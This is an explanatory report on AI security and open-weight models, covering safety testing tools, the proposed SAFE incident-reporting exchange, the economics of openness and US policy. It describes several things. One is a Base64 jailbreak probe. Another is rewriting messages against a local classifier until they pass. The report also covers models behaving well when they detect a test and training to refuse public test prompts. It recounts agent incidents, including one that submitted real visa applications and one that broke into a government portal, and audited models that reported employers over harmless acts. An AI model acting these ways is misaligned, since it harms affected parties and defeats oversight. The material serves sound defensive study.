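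The official kits adopted the revision quickly. According to Model Context Protocol, the TypeScript, Python, Go and C# kits all supported it on release day, 28 July, and the Rust kit supported it in a test version. GitHub (2026) had announced support in its own MCP server five days earlier, through a Go kit feature that lets the server work with both old and new applications. Claude did not yet support the revision on release day, but Anthropic said that support was coming.

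Many companies have a reason to upgrade besides security. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Manufact, which hosts thousands of MCP servers, reported that the new kit made Manufact's software package about 83% smaller and 25% faster. It also reported that servers without sessions were easier to run. The login changes came in the same release, so a company that upgrades for convenience can get them too. Fewer companies might have hurried to upgrade if the maintainers had published the security changes alone.

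A new kit helps only once developers install it and deploy the updated program, and some applications don't use an official kit. Login services are often separate products with their own release schedules. The previous revision, from November 2025, gives some idea of the delay. It made published profiles the preferred method, but the study that Zhou and colleagues released in May 2026 found that 1,118 of 2,428 OAuth servers still advertised automatic registration. Some of those servers may have supported published profiles as well.

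There seems to be no public count of how many servers, applications and login services follow the July rules. Padilla's last scan was four days before the final version came out, so it can't show the effect of the rules. Repeating Zhou and colleagues' tests on the same 119 servers would give the first real measure of how widely the fix has been adopted.

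## Open safety tools and shared incident reports

An MCP server can follow every rule of the protocol and still pass a planted instruction to the model. Developers therefore also need to test how models and agents behave, and some publish the tools they use.

### Four tools

garak, NVIDIA's open source vulnerability scanner for language models, takes a connection to a model and a choice of known attacks. It sends each attack repeatedly, examines the replies and reports how often the model gave way. One attack writes a phrase in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and asks the model to decode it. If the phrase appears in the reply, the attack has worked. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* also lists data leaks and prompt injection among the things garak can check before a model's release.

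garak misses attacks that nobody has added to it, and it can misjudge the ones it has. For some attacks it looks for the stock phrases of a refusal, such as "I can't help with that", and counts any answer without one as a success for the attacker. A model that replies with nonsense then fails the test, while one that apologises and helps anyway may pass. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) compared garak with three similar tools and found significant reliability problems in how they detected successful attacks. A garak score is more useful for comparing two versions of the same model than as a measure of how safe either one is. Other companies do rely on the tool, including Red Hat, which has built it into its own software for testing models.

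Inspect, which AISI published in May 2024, is a framework for building and running tests. The tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure (the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts) and a scoring rule. For a hacking task, the rule might require the agent to find a secret string on the target machine. Inspect returns the scores and a log of every message. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI agents, has moved its tests to Inspect. CAISI, under its earlier name, adapted a public test of prompt injection to run on it.

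Two results from the same framework may not be comparable. If a model solves a task in 30% of single attempts, a tester who allows five attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Inspect's logs record settings such as the number of attempts, so another team can repeat the run with the same ones. But Inspect can't check whether a task measures anything important, and a badly chosen task gives a precise but useless score.

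Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, searches for behaviour that a fixed list of questions would miss. The tester describes a situation in ordinary language, such as the model finding evidence of fraud at a company it works for. An auditor model then plays the user and the company's software over many turns, adapting to what the tested model does. A judge model scores the transcripts for problems such as deception and flattery, and the tester reads the worst ones.

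Anthropic's first run of its open audit tool covered 14 models and 111 situations. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out safest, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. The ranking is weak evidence by itself because Anthropic chose both the situations and the judge, but anyone can rerun the audit with a different judge. AISI used an early version of the tool in its own tests of Sonnet 4.5.

The same run showed that Petri's results can be hard to interpret. Some models tried to report their fictional employer for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. They may have been responding more to the story's scandalous tone than to any harm in it. Petri can also miss bad behaviour if the tested model recognises that the company isn't real and behaves well for that reason. In January 2026, Anthropic added a check for unrealistic situations, which makes this less likely but still possible.

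In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier in two sizes. It takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A games forum could write a policy that allows talk of killing characters but bans the sale of stolen accounts, then change the policy later without retraining the model.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an item as correct only if every verdict was right. OpenAI reports that the larger version got 46.3% of items right on this in-house test, slightly more than the 43.2% of the much bigger GPT-5. It also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better on complex risks, and that gpt-oss-safeguard may be too slow and expensive to run on all the content a large site receives.

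### A file format that removes an attack

Safetensors is a file format for model weights, not a testing tool. It solves one problem more completely than the four tools solve theirs.

Developers used to store model weights mostly in pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file lists instructions for rebuilding those objects, which can include running any function on the computer. Someone who downloaded a model could therefore run an attacker's program just by loading the file.

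A Safetensors file contains a header and a block of numbers. The header for a tiny model might look like this:

```
{"layer1": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 12]}}
```

It describes a table of two rows and three columns. Each of the six numbers takes up two bytes, so the table fills the first 12 bytes of the block. The loading program checks the sizes and copies the numbers into memory. An attacker can put false numbers in the file, but the format cannot express an instruction to run a program.

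A scanner for malicious pickle files has to recognise every trick an attacker might use. If everyone adopts the Safetensors format, users can refuse all pickle files instead of scanning them. The program that loads Safetensors files could still contain an ordinary bug, so Hugging Face and two partners paid the security company Trail of Bits to audit it in 2023. The auditors found no flaw that would let an attacker run code. The format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, or against separate programs that a developer ships with a model.

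A format that competitors all depend on needs an owner they trust. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that Hugging Face has offered one such format, Safetensors, to the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after widely used software for training models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA is set to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, which makes such an owner more important.

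### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter to Washington, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share tools of this kind. The alliance was founded on the argument that defenders need AI they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines, and it relies heavily on the Hugging Face incident to support this. NVIDIA accepts that people can misuse open models and says the world needs closed models too.

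The more original part of the argument is about agents. NVIDIA points out that an agent's safety depends on its permissions, harness, filters and logs as well as on its model. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* similarly calls the harness the scaffolding that determines how an agent behaves. The case for open harnesses is stronger than the case for open weights, because outsiders can read and repair a harness.

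Gene Moody of the security company Action1 pointed out to Infosecurity Magazine that users can remove any safety tool they run themselves (*NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*). The alliance can therefore mainly help companies that want to keep their own agents under control.

Nearly 40 companies joined the alliance at launch, including Microsoft, Cisco and Adobe. By 4 August, when Amazon joined, it had more than 120 members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were absent at launch, although Google and OpenAI had just signed the open letter. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that they were still absent in October, as was Meta. Asked about OpenAI, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said only that several big companies hadn't signed up and that hundreds of others were waiting for approval.

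Weatherford also said that NVIDIA wanted to get ahead of discussions in Washington about new AI laws. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, sees the same motive in many new AI security initiatives. A political motive is a reason to look at what the members publish, though it doesn't make a tool worse.

Members of the alliance have published many open safety tools. Uber open-sourced key parts of the system it uses to reconstruct what its agents did, from the prompt to the result. That system covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Microsoft's RAMPART turns past incidents into tests that run again whenever developers change their software. NVIDIA's OpenShell restricts what an agent can see and do. Many of these projects would probably have existed without the alliance, and NVIDIA's list of them includes no independent tests of how well they work.

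In September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which also runs Akrites, the shared response team for open source flaws. On 1 December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft and other alliance members. It combines shared definitions of risks, tests for those risks and further training to reduce them. Most of the earlier contributions were not joint products.

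### The proposed incident exchange

The alliance's most ambitious project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for learning from incidents involving AI agents. Members including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat drafted it, and the Linux Foundation published the draft for comment on 4 August 2026.

Developers can already report software flaws through established channels, but these don't suit AI agents well. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that there is no patch to issue when a model uses access it shouldn't have (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because nobody publishes an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary.

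The incident reports that companies do publish come late and are incomplete. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on 59 public incidents, collected by the company Manifold Security, in which agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

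SAFE's members would include model developers, companies that use agents, cloud providers and independent researchers. They would have to report when an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't be there. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes a rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so an incident still counts if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

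The draft sets these deadlines, as Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe them:

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary account, if security and legal constraints allow |
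| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

The public would see the preliminary account, but the full evidence would stay confidential. Government agencies could take part as observers but would not control the findings.

An incident from 2026 shows how a failure could become a common control. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that Anthropic had told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way. Under the draft, SAFE would handle such a case roughly as follows:

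1. Anthropic, if it were a member, would preserve the prompts, the agent's actions, its permissions and the exact versions of the model and safeguards.
2. Reviewers would ask which control had failed. Here the agent could reach the open internet from what should have been a closed test.
3. They would look for the same failure in other members' reports.
4. If it recurred, SAFE would recommend a control. The draft's own examples for this kind of failure include blocking all network connections except those on an approved list, and stopping the agent automatically when it is unclear what it may do.
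5. SAFE could publish the control as a ready-made configuration, with a test that makes a practice page fail and checks whether the agent goes elsewhere.

That last step is the most useful part of the proposal, because a company that never had the incident could run the test the same day without knowing whose agent had failed.

The deadlines would help less with incidents that nobody has noticed. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August but told the Australian authorities only on 10 September, through a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. If the four business days run from discovery, the report to SAFE would have been due by 4 September at the latest. But the deadline wouldn't have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach.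 Better logs and monitoring might have, but SAFE can only recommend those.

The Linux Foundation compares SAFE with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others in aviation. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that a pilot reports to NASA within ten days, which gives pilots a reason to be candid. SAFE has no such safe harbour, and a private alliance couldn't create one that binds courts or regulators.

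Hoefer explains that a useful incident report covers what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been very little pushback on a draft and that people wanted to share, but he was speaking before anyone had to hand over an embarrassing log. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that governments pilot safe harbours and require independent investigation of serious incidents.

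The missing members are a bigger problem for SAFE than for the alliance's tools, which anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the agents in the incidents that prompted the proposal, so they held most of the evidence that SAFE is meant to preserve. Hugging Face could report what an intruder did on its servers, but not what instructions the intruder had received. OpenAI supports common reporting rules, which its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has compared to the standards for software vulnerabilities. But he was talking about government rules, and the company hasn't committed to a deadline of its own.

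SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. Since then there has been no public sign that SAFE has accepted a report or issued a control. Other channels are further along. In October three US agencies published voluntary guidance with channels for reporting incidents and near misses in the training and testing of AI agents. Researchers at MIT have built FLARE-AI, a system for reporting flaws in AI models. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* explains that even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report, and that reporting a flaw to one developer doesn't inform the others.

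### What people learn from a public test

Attackers can also download the tools. Someone who wants to get a fraudulent message past gpt-oss-safeguard can run the classifier on their own computer and rewrite the message until it is accepted. Suppose each rewrite has an independent 2% chance of being accepted. The attacker then has an 18% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and an 87% chance within 100. If the classifier were available only through a service, the operator might notice and block the account after the first ten.

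Kerckhoffs's principle offers a partial reply, because the written policy that a site gives gpt-oss-safeguard is a little like a key. The site can keep the policy secret and change it, so an attacker who practises against a guessed policy may still fail against the real one. But most sites ban similar things, which makes the policy easy to guess, and a trick that confuses the classifier itself might work under any policy.

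Publishing garak's attacks reveals less, since most of them were already public. The greater danger is that developers train their models on the test. This can raise a model's score much more than its safety, because the model can learn to refuse the exact prompts in a public collection and still answer the same requests when they are reworded.

A private set of similar prompts can reveal this. If a model refuses 98% of the public prompts and 80% of equally difficult private ones, its developer has probably trained on the public set, deliberately or not. Inspect suits this approach because the framework can be public while the tasks stay private. But outsiders can't check whether private tasks are fair. And if testers send the tasks to a closed model, its developer can read them, so testers need an agreement with the developer or a steady supply of new tasks.

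### When everyone uses the same tools

Shared tools can also give all their users the same blind spots. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced definitions of risk that NVIDIA and Microsoft wrote for businesses. Model Risk Bench uses these definitions, and so does the Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A developer can therefore use Model Risk Bench to find a weakness, train it away and then rank higher in the index. If the definitions leave out some kind of harm, this process won't reveal it.

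Supporters can fairly reply that nobody could compare the results without common definitions. If one tool counts a rude answer as a failure and another counts only dangerous instructions, a buyer learns very little from comparing their scores. The Safety Index also tests legitimate requests, so a model can't do well just by refusing everything.

Using several tools helps if they miss different things. Suppose two scanners each catch 80 of 100 faults. Together they catch about 96 if their misses are unrelated, but only 80 if they miss the same 20. Tools that look independent may still miss many of the same faults. Petri runs on Inspect, so a bug in Inspect could affect both, and two audits that use the same judge model will share its mistakes.

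Testers could measure the overlap between tools by planting known faults in a set of models and giving the models to teams that use different tools, much as AISI did with models trained to underperform. A company that already uses garak would then know which second tool catches the most faults that garak misses. That may not be the tool with the highest overall score.

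## Openness, innovation and who pays for it

garak, Inspect and Petri cost nothing to download, but somebody pays the people who write and maintain them. Supporters of openness expect society to get the money back through faster innovation. The July letter makes that claim for model weights, and economists have tried to put numbers on it, first for software and more recently for models.

### How openness could speed innovation

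Open weights lower the cost of starting an AI business. A small company that wants to build a legal research tool needs computers to run a model, but it doesn't have to train one. It can also improve a model that someone else has trained. Tunguz, an investor, gives the example of the coding company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 and sold it for about an eighth of the price of comparable models.

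Openness also lets suppliers compete to run the same model. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 companies offering the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. In the summer of 2025, the average price per million tokens, weighted by use, was $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed models.

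A customer using an open model can switch hosts and keep the same weights. A customer who leaves a closed model's developer usually has to change models too, and prompts written for the old model may work less well on the new one. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, says the payments company Stripe cut the cost of running its models by 73% after moving to open ones.

Free weights save companies the cost of training a model, but making it work inside a business takes extra work and money. In a survey for the non-profit Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that AI projects reached production 67% of the time with help from an established vendor and 33% when companies did everything themselves.

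### The value of open source software

The best-known estimate of what ordinary open source software is worth comes from *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. They used the size of each program's code to estimate what it would cost to write again. Tidelift explains that they then used data scraped from websites to find out which programs people use.

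Rewriting the most widely used open source programs once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses them had to buy or build its own replacement, the total cost would be $8.8 trillion, according to the Open Logistics Foundation, or about 2,100 times as much.

The gap comes from counting the same program many times. Suppose a library costs $100,000 to write and 2,000 companies use it. If each company wrote its own replacement, the total would be $200 million. In practice, one company would probably write the library and sell it to the others for, say, $1,000 each, for a total of about $2 million. The $8.8 trillion is therefore best read as an upper limit.

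The estimate also depends heavily on a few programs. heise online's *Harvard study* reports that code in one programming language, Go, accounts for more than $5 trillion of the total but only about a fifth of the cost of rewriting everything. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, calls the study fundamentally flawed, though helpful in parts, and notes that the Linux Foundation sponsored it.

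Even a perfect estimate would measure how much users save, not how much faster they invent things. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* nevertheless cites the figure as a reason not to restrict open weights. The estimate is relevant to the software underneath every AI system, open or closed, but it doesn't cover weights.

### A third of the work, four percent of the money

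For models, the most quoted figures come from Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI*, published in July 2026. Krikorian's summary is that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and bring in about four percent of the money. The two numbers come from different studies of OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models.

The third comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by people at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It adds up the tokens going into and out of each model and finds that open-weight models had reached about a third of the total by late 2025.

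Nagle and Yue estimated the four percent figure for May to September 2025 without seeing any company's accounts. They multiplied each model's tokens by its listed price, using the cheapest host where there were several, and got 4.18% of revenue for open models. Open models handled only 20.67% of tokens in those months, so the four percent revenue share should be paired with a token share of about a fifth. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), from the Open Source Initiative, pairs them this way when it quotes Mozilla's report.

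The difference matters because revenue follows from volume and price. Nagle and Yue found that open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones. If *s* is the open share of tokens and *p* is the open price divided by the closed price, the open share of revenue is

*sp* / (*sp* + 1 − *s*)

With *s* = 0.2067 and *p* = 0.1566, this gives 3.9%, close to what they measured. With *s* = 1/3 and the same prices, it gives 7.3%, nearly twice Mozilla's figure.

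Neither study covers the whole market. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles about 1% of the market or less, and its customers have chosen a service that makes switching between models easy. The data leave out chatbot subscriptions and models that companies run on their own machines. Tokens are also a poor measure of work, because a coding agent can use a million on one task while a short factual answer might take a hundred. When Mozilla counted requests on OpenRouter, closed-model companies were ahead, with Google alone at 28.7%.

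The figures also became outdated quickly. Vercel, which runs a similar service, publishes monthly shares for its own customers. The table combines Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and its July update with later figures from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* and Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The last column is derived from the other two.

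| 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Open price as a share of closed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | just under 4% | 10% |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% | 18% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 13% |
| September | 71% | about 23% | 12% |

Vercel calculates spending from list prices, and its customers are no more typical than OpenRouter's. Even so, revenue from open models had risen a lot by September because people used them more, while they remained much cheaper than closed models. Their small share of revenue mostly reflects the low prices that supporters of open models promised, though Krikorian treats it as a sign that closed companies are capturing the value.

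It is harder to explain why customers pay more for a closed model that scores worse. In 2025, the open Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue simulated moving all such customers to better, cheaper open models and estimated that the market would save $24.8 billion a year.

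That is an estimate of what people could save if only price and test scores mattered. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may also be paying for reliability, support or a supplier they trust. They also estimated that users of open models would have to pay only $0.35 to $1.23 billion more if those models disappeared. Many of those users could have switched to cheap closed models. This smaller figure is the better guide to what open models were saving their users in 2025, although it leaves out the value of building on them and any pressure they put on closed models' prices.

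### The free-rider problem

Low prices are good for users but make it harder to recover the cost of training. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any company host it and keep the revenue. Z.AI has to compete with hosts that paid nothing towards the training and so can charge little more than the cost of their computers. Economists call it free riding when someone benefits from something without helping to pay for it.

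Shared safety work has the same problem. Suppose auditing a library costs $1 million and would save each of 100 companies $50,000. The audit is worth $5 million in total, but no company will spend $1 million to save $50,000, and each would rather wait for the others to pay. If one cloud company stands to lose $1.5 million without the audit, it may pay for the whole thing and let everyone else benefit.

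This helps explain why OpenSSL had so little money before Heartbleed, and why a few very large companies paid for the March 2026 grants to open source security. A company that pays alone will naturally choose work that protects its own systems, so code that matters a little to everybody can go neglected. The work also depends on few people. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou found that about 5% of developers produced 96% of the value to users.

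Developers of open and closed models free ride on each other. Closed developers train their models with open source software and published research. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of distillation, meaning training models on Claude's outputs. Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if such claims are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

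Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to a model's owner. They conclude that owners who release open models must be counting on longer-term gains.

### What the backers gain

Chip makers have a fairly clear gain from open models, because if a customer with $100 to spend on AI pays the model's developer less, more is left for computers. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes NVIDIA's open models as a bet that customisable AI will increase demand for its chips and software. Cloud companies also earn money from the computers that run open models, but their interests are mixed because Microsoft sells access to GPT-5 and Amazon sells access to Claude.

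Companies that sell closed models gain when customers have no good free alternative. Axios writes that the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the best AI remaining scarce and lucrative. On Vercel's service, Anthropic received 61% of all spending in June for 32% of the tokens. A rule restricting open models would probably help Anthropic, though its CEO, Dario Amodei, says he doesn't want a ban.

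Mozilla, though a non-profit, also plans to build an agent harness as a source of revenue, according to Open Source For You's *Mozilla Challenges Monopolies With Inaugural State of Open Source AI Report* (2026). China's government may be funding some open models to spread Chinese technology, though Artzi cautions that outsiders can't tell how much support the companies receive.

Much of the research also has sponsors with a stake in the results. Andreessen Horowitz, whose staff helped write the OpenRouter study, has invested in OpenRouter and signed the July letter. Nagle holds a position at the Linux Foundation, and Meta's *New research* advertises a Linux Foundation study of open source AI's benefits that Meta commissioned. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, and Nagle and Yue published the small estimate of realised savings alongside the large one.

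Either side's financial interests are a poor test of its safety argument, because they don't affect whether a model such as Kimi K3 can break into a network. Krikorian observes that the loudest warnings about open models came at about the time competition was moving away from models. But he also places Amodei's warning to Congress in 2023, when running a model as good as GPT-4 cost about 50 times as much as it does now. Google and OpenAI signed the July letter even though they sell closed models.

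### Lock-in through the agent framework

Krikorian's more important argument is that customers can escape dependence on one model but instead become dependent on a harness, the software around the model. He writes that two developers can put the same open model into a nurse-advice line and a scam-call operation, because the harness determines what the model can access, remember and do. He compares customers who depend on a harness to farmers who own their tractors but can't control the software inside them.

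If a company's agent has handled customer complaints for a year, its harness might hold notes about each customer, rules on which refunds need approval, and instructions that staff have refined through trial and error. Changing the model might take one line in a settings file, but changing the harness means moving all of that material. If the vendor keeps it in a private format, the company may have to start again. MCP makes the connections to tools easier to rebuild, but it doesn't transfer the agent's memory.

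Some evidence suggests that developers who control both layers have an advantage. Mozilla's report describes an independent harness that beat an AI company's own by almost 22 percentage points on a coding test. Within two months, the company had tuned its harness to its newest model and overtaken the best independent harness. A better product gives customers a reason to accept the combined package, though that isn't the same as lock-in, and this is only one case.

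Opening the model wouldn't necessarily prevent this. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a hypothetical company that gets better at adapting one developer's model the longer it uses it. That experience can keep the company with the developer even when openness makes rival models easier to use. The company is less tied to the developer if it can take that experience with it when it switches. This supports Krikorian's advice to store an agent's memory in portable formats and keep a second model ready.

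Lock-in also matters for safety, because the harness controls which actions the AI may take. A company that finds its harness approves risky actions too easily should be able to fix it or switch to another. An open harness allows both, provided the company can also export its data. Not all the big AI companies are closing this layer, though. SpaceXAI published the code of its coding harness, Grok Build, in July 2026.

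### Does faster innovation make AI safer?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined how openness affects the pace and safety of AI development. He distinguished three kinds of openness: about source code, science and data; about safety methods; and about an organisation's goals and plans. He expected openness to spread the benefits of AI more widely in the short term, but he worried most about the later race to build AI far more capable than people.

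The argument depends on how far ahead the leader is. Suppose one developer is ten months ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months to make its system safe. It can do that work and still finish first. If it publishes its methods and its lead shrinks to four months, doing the same work would put it two months behind the rival. The leader may then cut its safety work short, and a less careful rival might win anyway. Bostrom therefore favoured partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and examine its plans but don't necessarily get everything they would need to copy the system.

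Closed models have had only a short lead over open ones. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Nagle and Yue found that the best open model took 27 weeks to match the best closed one in early 2024 and 13 weeks a year later. This doesn't prove that openness caused the drop or that anyone did less safety work because of it. Closed developers also race one another. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, petitioned the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, according to Axios.

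Openness could even weaken one incentive to race, because coming first is worth less if everyone soon gets the same model. A direct test would be to measure how long each developer spends on safety checks before a release and whether that time shrinks as rivals get closer, since figures on tokens and prices can't settle the question.

The main reply to Bostrom's worry is that slowing the spread of AI leaves fewer people in control of it. Mozilla's Mark Surman, writing in Fortune (2026), contrasts technology controlled by a few large corporations with open source AI that anyone can use and inspect. Bostrom also took this danger seriously, and distinguished the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend from the problem of getting those makers to use it for the common good. A perfectly controlled system could still help a company or government dominate everyone else, and a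 long lead over competitors would make that easier.

Open weights reduce this danger by taking away the developer's power to refuse access. They do less to limit other kinds of power. If two organisations hold the same weights, the one with a thousand times as many chips can run a thousand times as many agents. Use of open models is also concentrated. According to the Open Source Initiative, about 200 of the two million models on Hugging Face account for nearly half of all downloads. A few developers' training choices therefore become the defaults for everyone who builds on their models.

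## Government rules for open models and agent standards

Many of those defaults now come from China. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the past year, according to a House of Representatives report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). American politicians therefore often treat open weights as part of the rivalry with China, and a rule that helps the United States compete may do little for safety.

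### What the letter's signatories and Anthropic want

In the July letter, which Microsoft hosts, the signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluating models. They also want it to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

In his reply for Anthropic, Dario Amodei asks the US to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against industrial-scale distillation (training on another model's outputs), and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from the tests.

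Both sides oppose a ban on open weights. Amodei argues that stopping American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Both sides also want targeted rules on distillation, though they would probably set different limits. The signatories call distillation a normal technique and object only to "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Neither text specifies how much copying should be allowed.

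The letter doesn't mention chip exports, which matter a great deal to NVIDIA, one of its signatories.

The disagreement over testing is the hardest to settle. The signatories favour rigorous evaluation but want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". A test before release can only show what a model could do, so lawmakers who waited for demonstrated harm would be acting after the weights were public.

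### US policy in December 2026

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order says its testing section does not authorise mandatory licensing.

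CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that most of the major American developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. The order may therefore have changed little for them. Its threshold depends only on hacking ability, so it wouldn't cover a model that was dangerous only because of its biology capabilities.

The order doesn't mention open weights. Officials told AI companies at a private meeting on 4 August that the framework for these tests would leave out open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times). The next day, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering adding them later.

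Outsiders can't tell whether that has happened, because the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, is secret. On 30 October the government refused to release it, or any of 29 related records, to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026)). The government says disclosure could gravely damage national security. That is a good reason to hide the hacking tests, but a weaker reason to hide which kinds of model the programme covers.

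The programme is voluntary, so Chinese developers could have declined to take part anyway, and CAISI can test any model once its weights are public. But a test is most useful before an open release, while the developer can still decide not to release the weights. Thirty days would also have been nearly three times the 11 days planned between Kimi K3's launch as a service and the release of its weights.

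On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of checks: controls on how models behave in training and use, an internal team to verify the controls, outside auditors, and a committee of the company's board. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). NVIDIA and Meta also publish open models, which they can monitor during training but not when other people run them on their own computers.

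The measures with legal force are narrower. One is a Department of Homeland Security order dated 24 July, the same day as the open letter. It requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' tools built on DeepSeek, and to stop buying them, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions.

Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's online service, which stores data in China and collects personal information. An agency that ran the weights on its own machines would avoid those problems. The department adds that the models themselves may contain malware or other flaws, but the research it cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The order also does not cover other Chinese developers. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

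The other measure is closer to what Amodei asked for. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has covered certain data centres outside the US that remotely supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Some existing operators need permission to continue after 17 February 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year, according to VOA (2026). That would give defenders longer to prepare. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but thinks the pressure could eventually make China's AI industry less dependent on foreign supplies.

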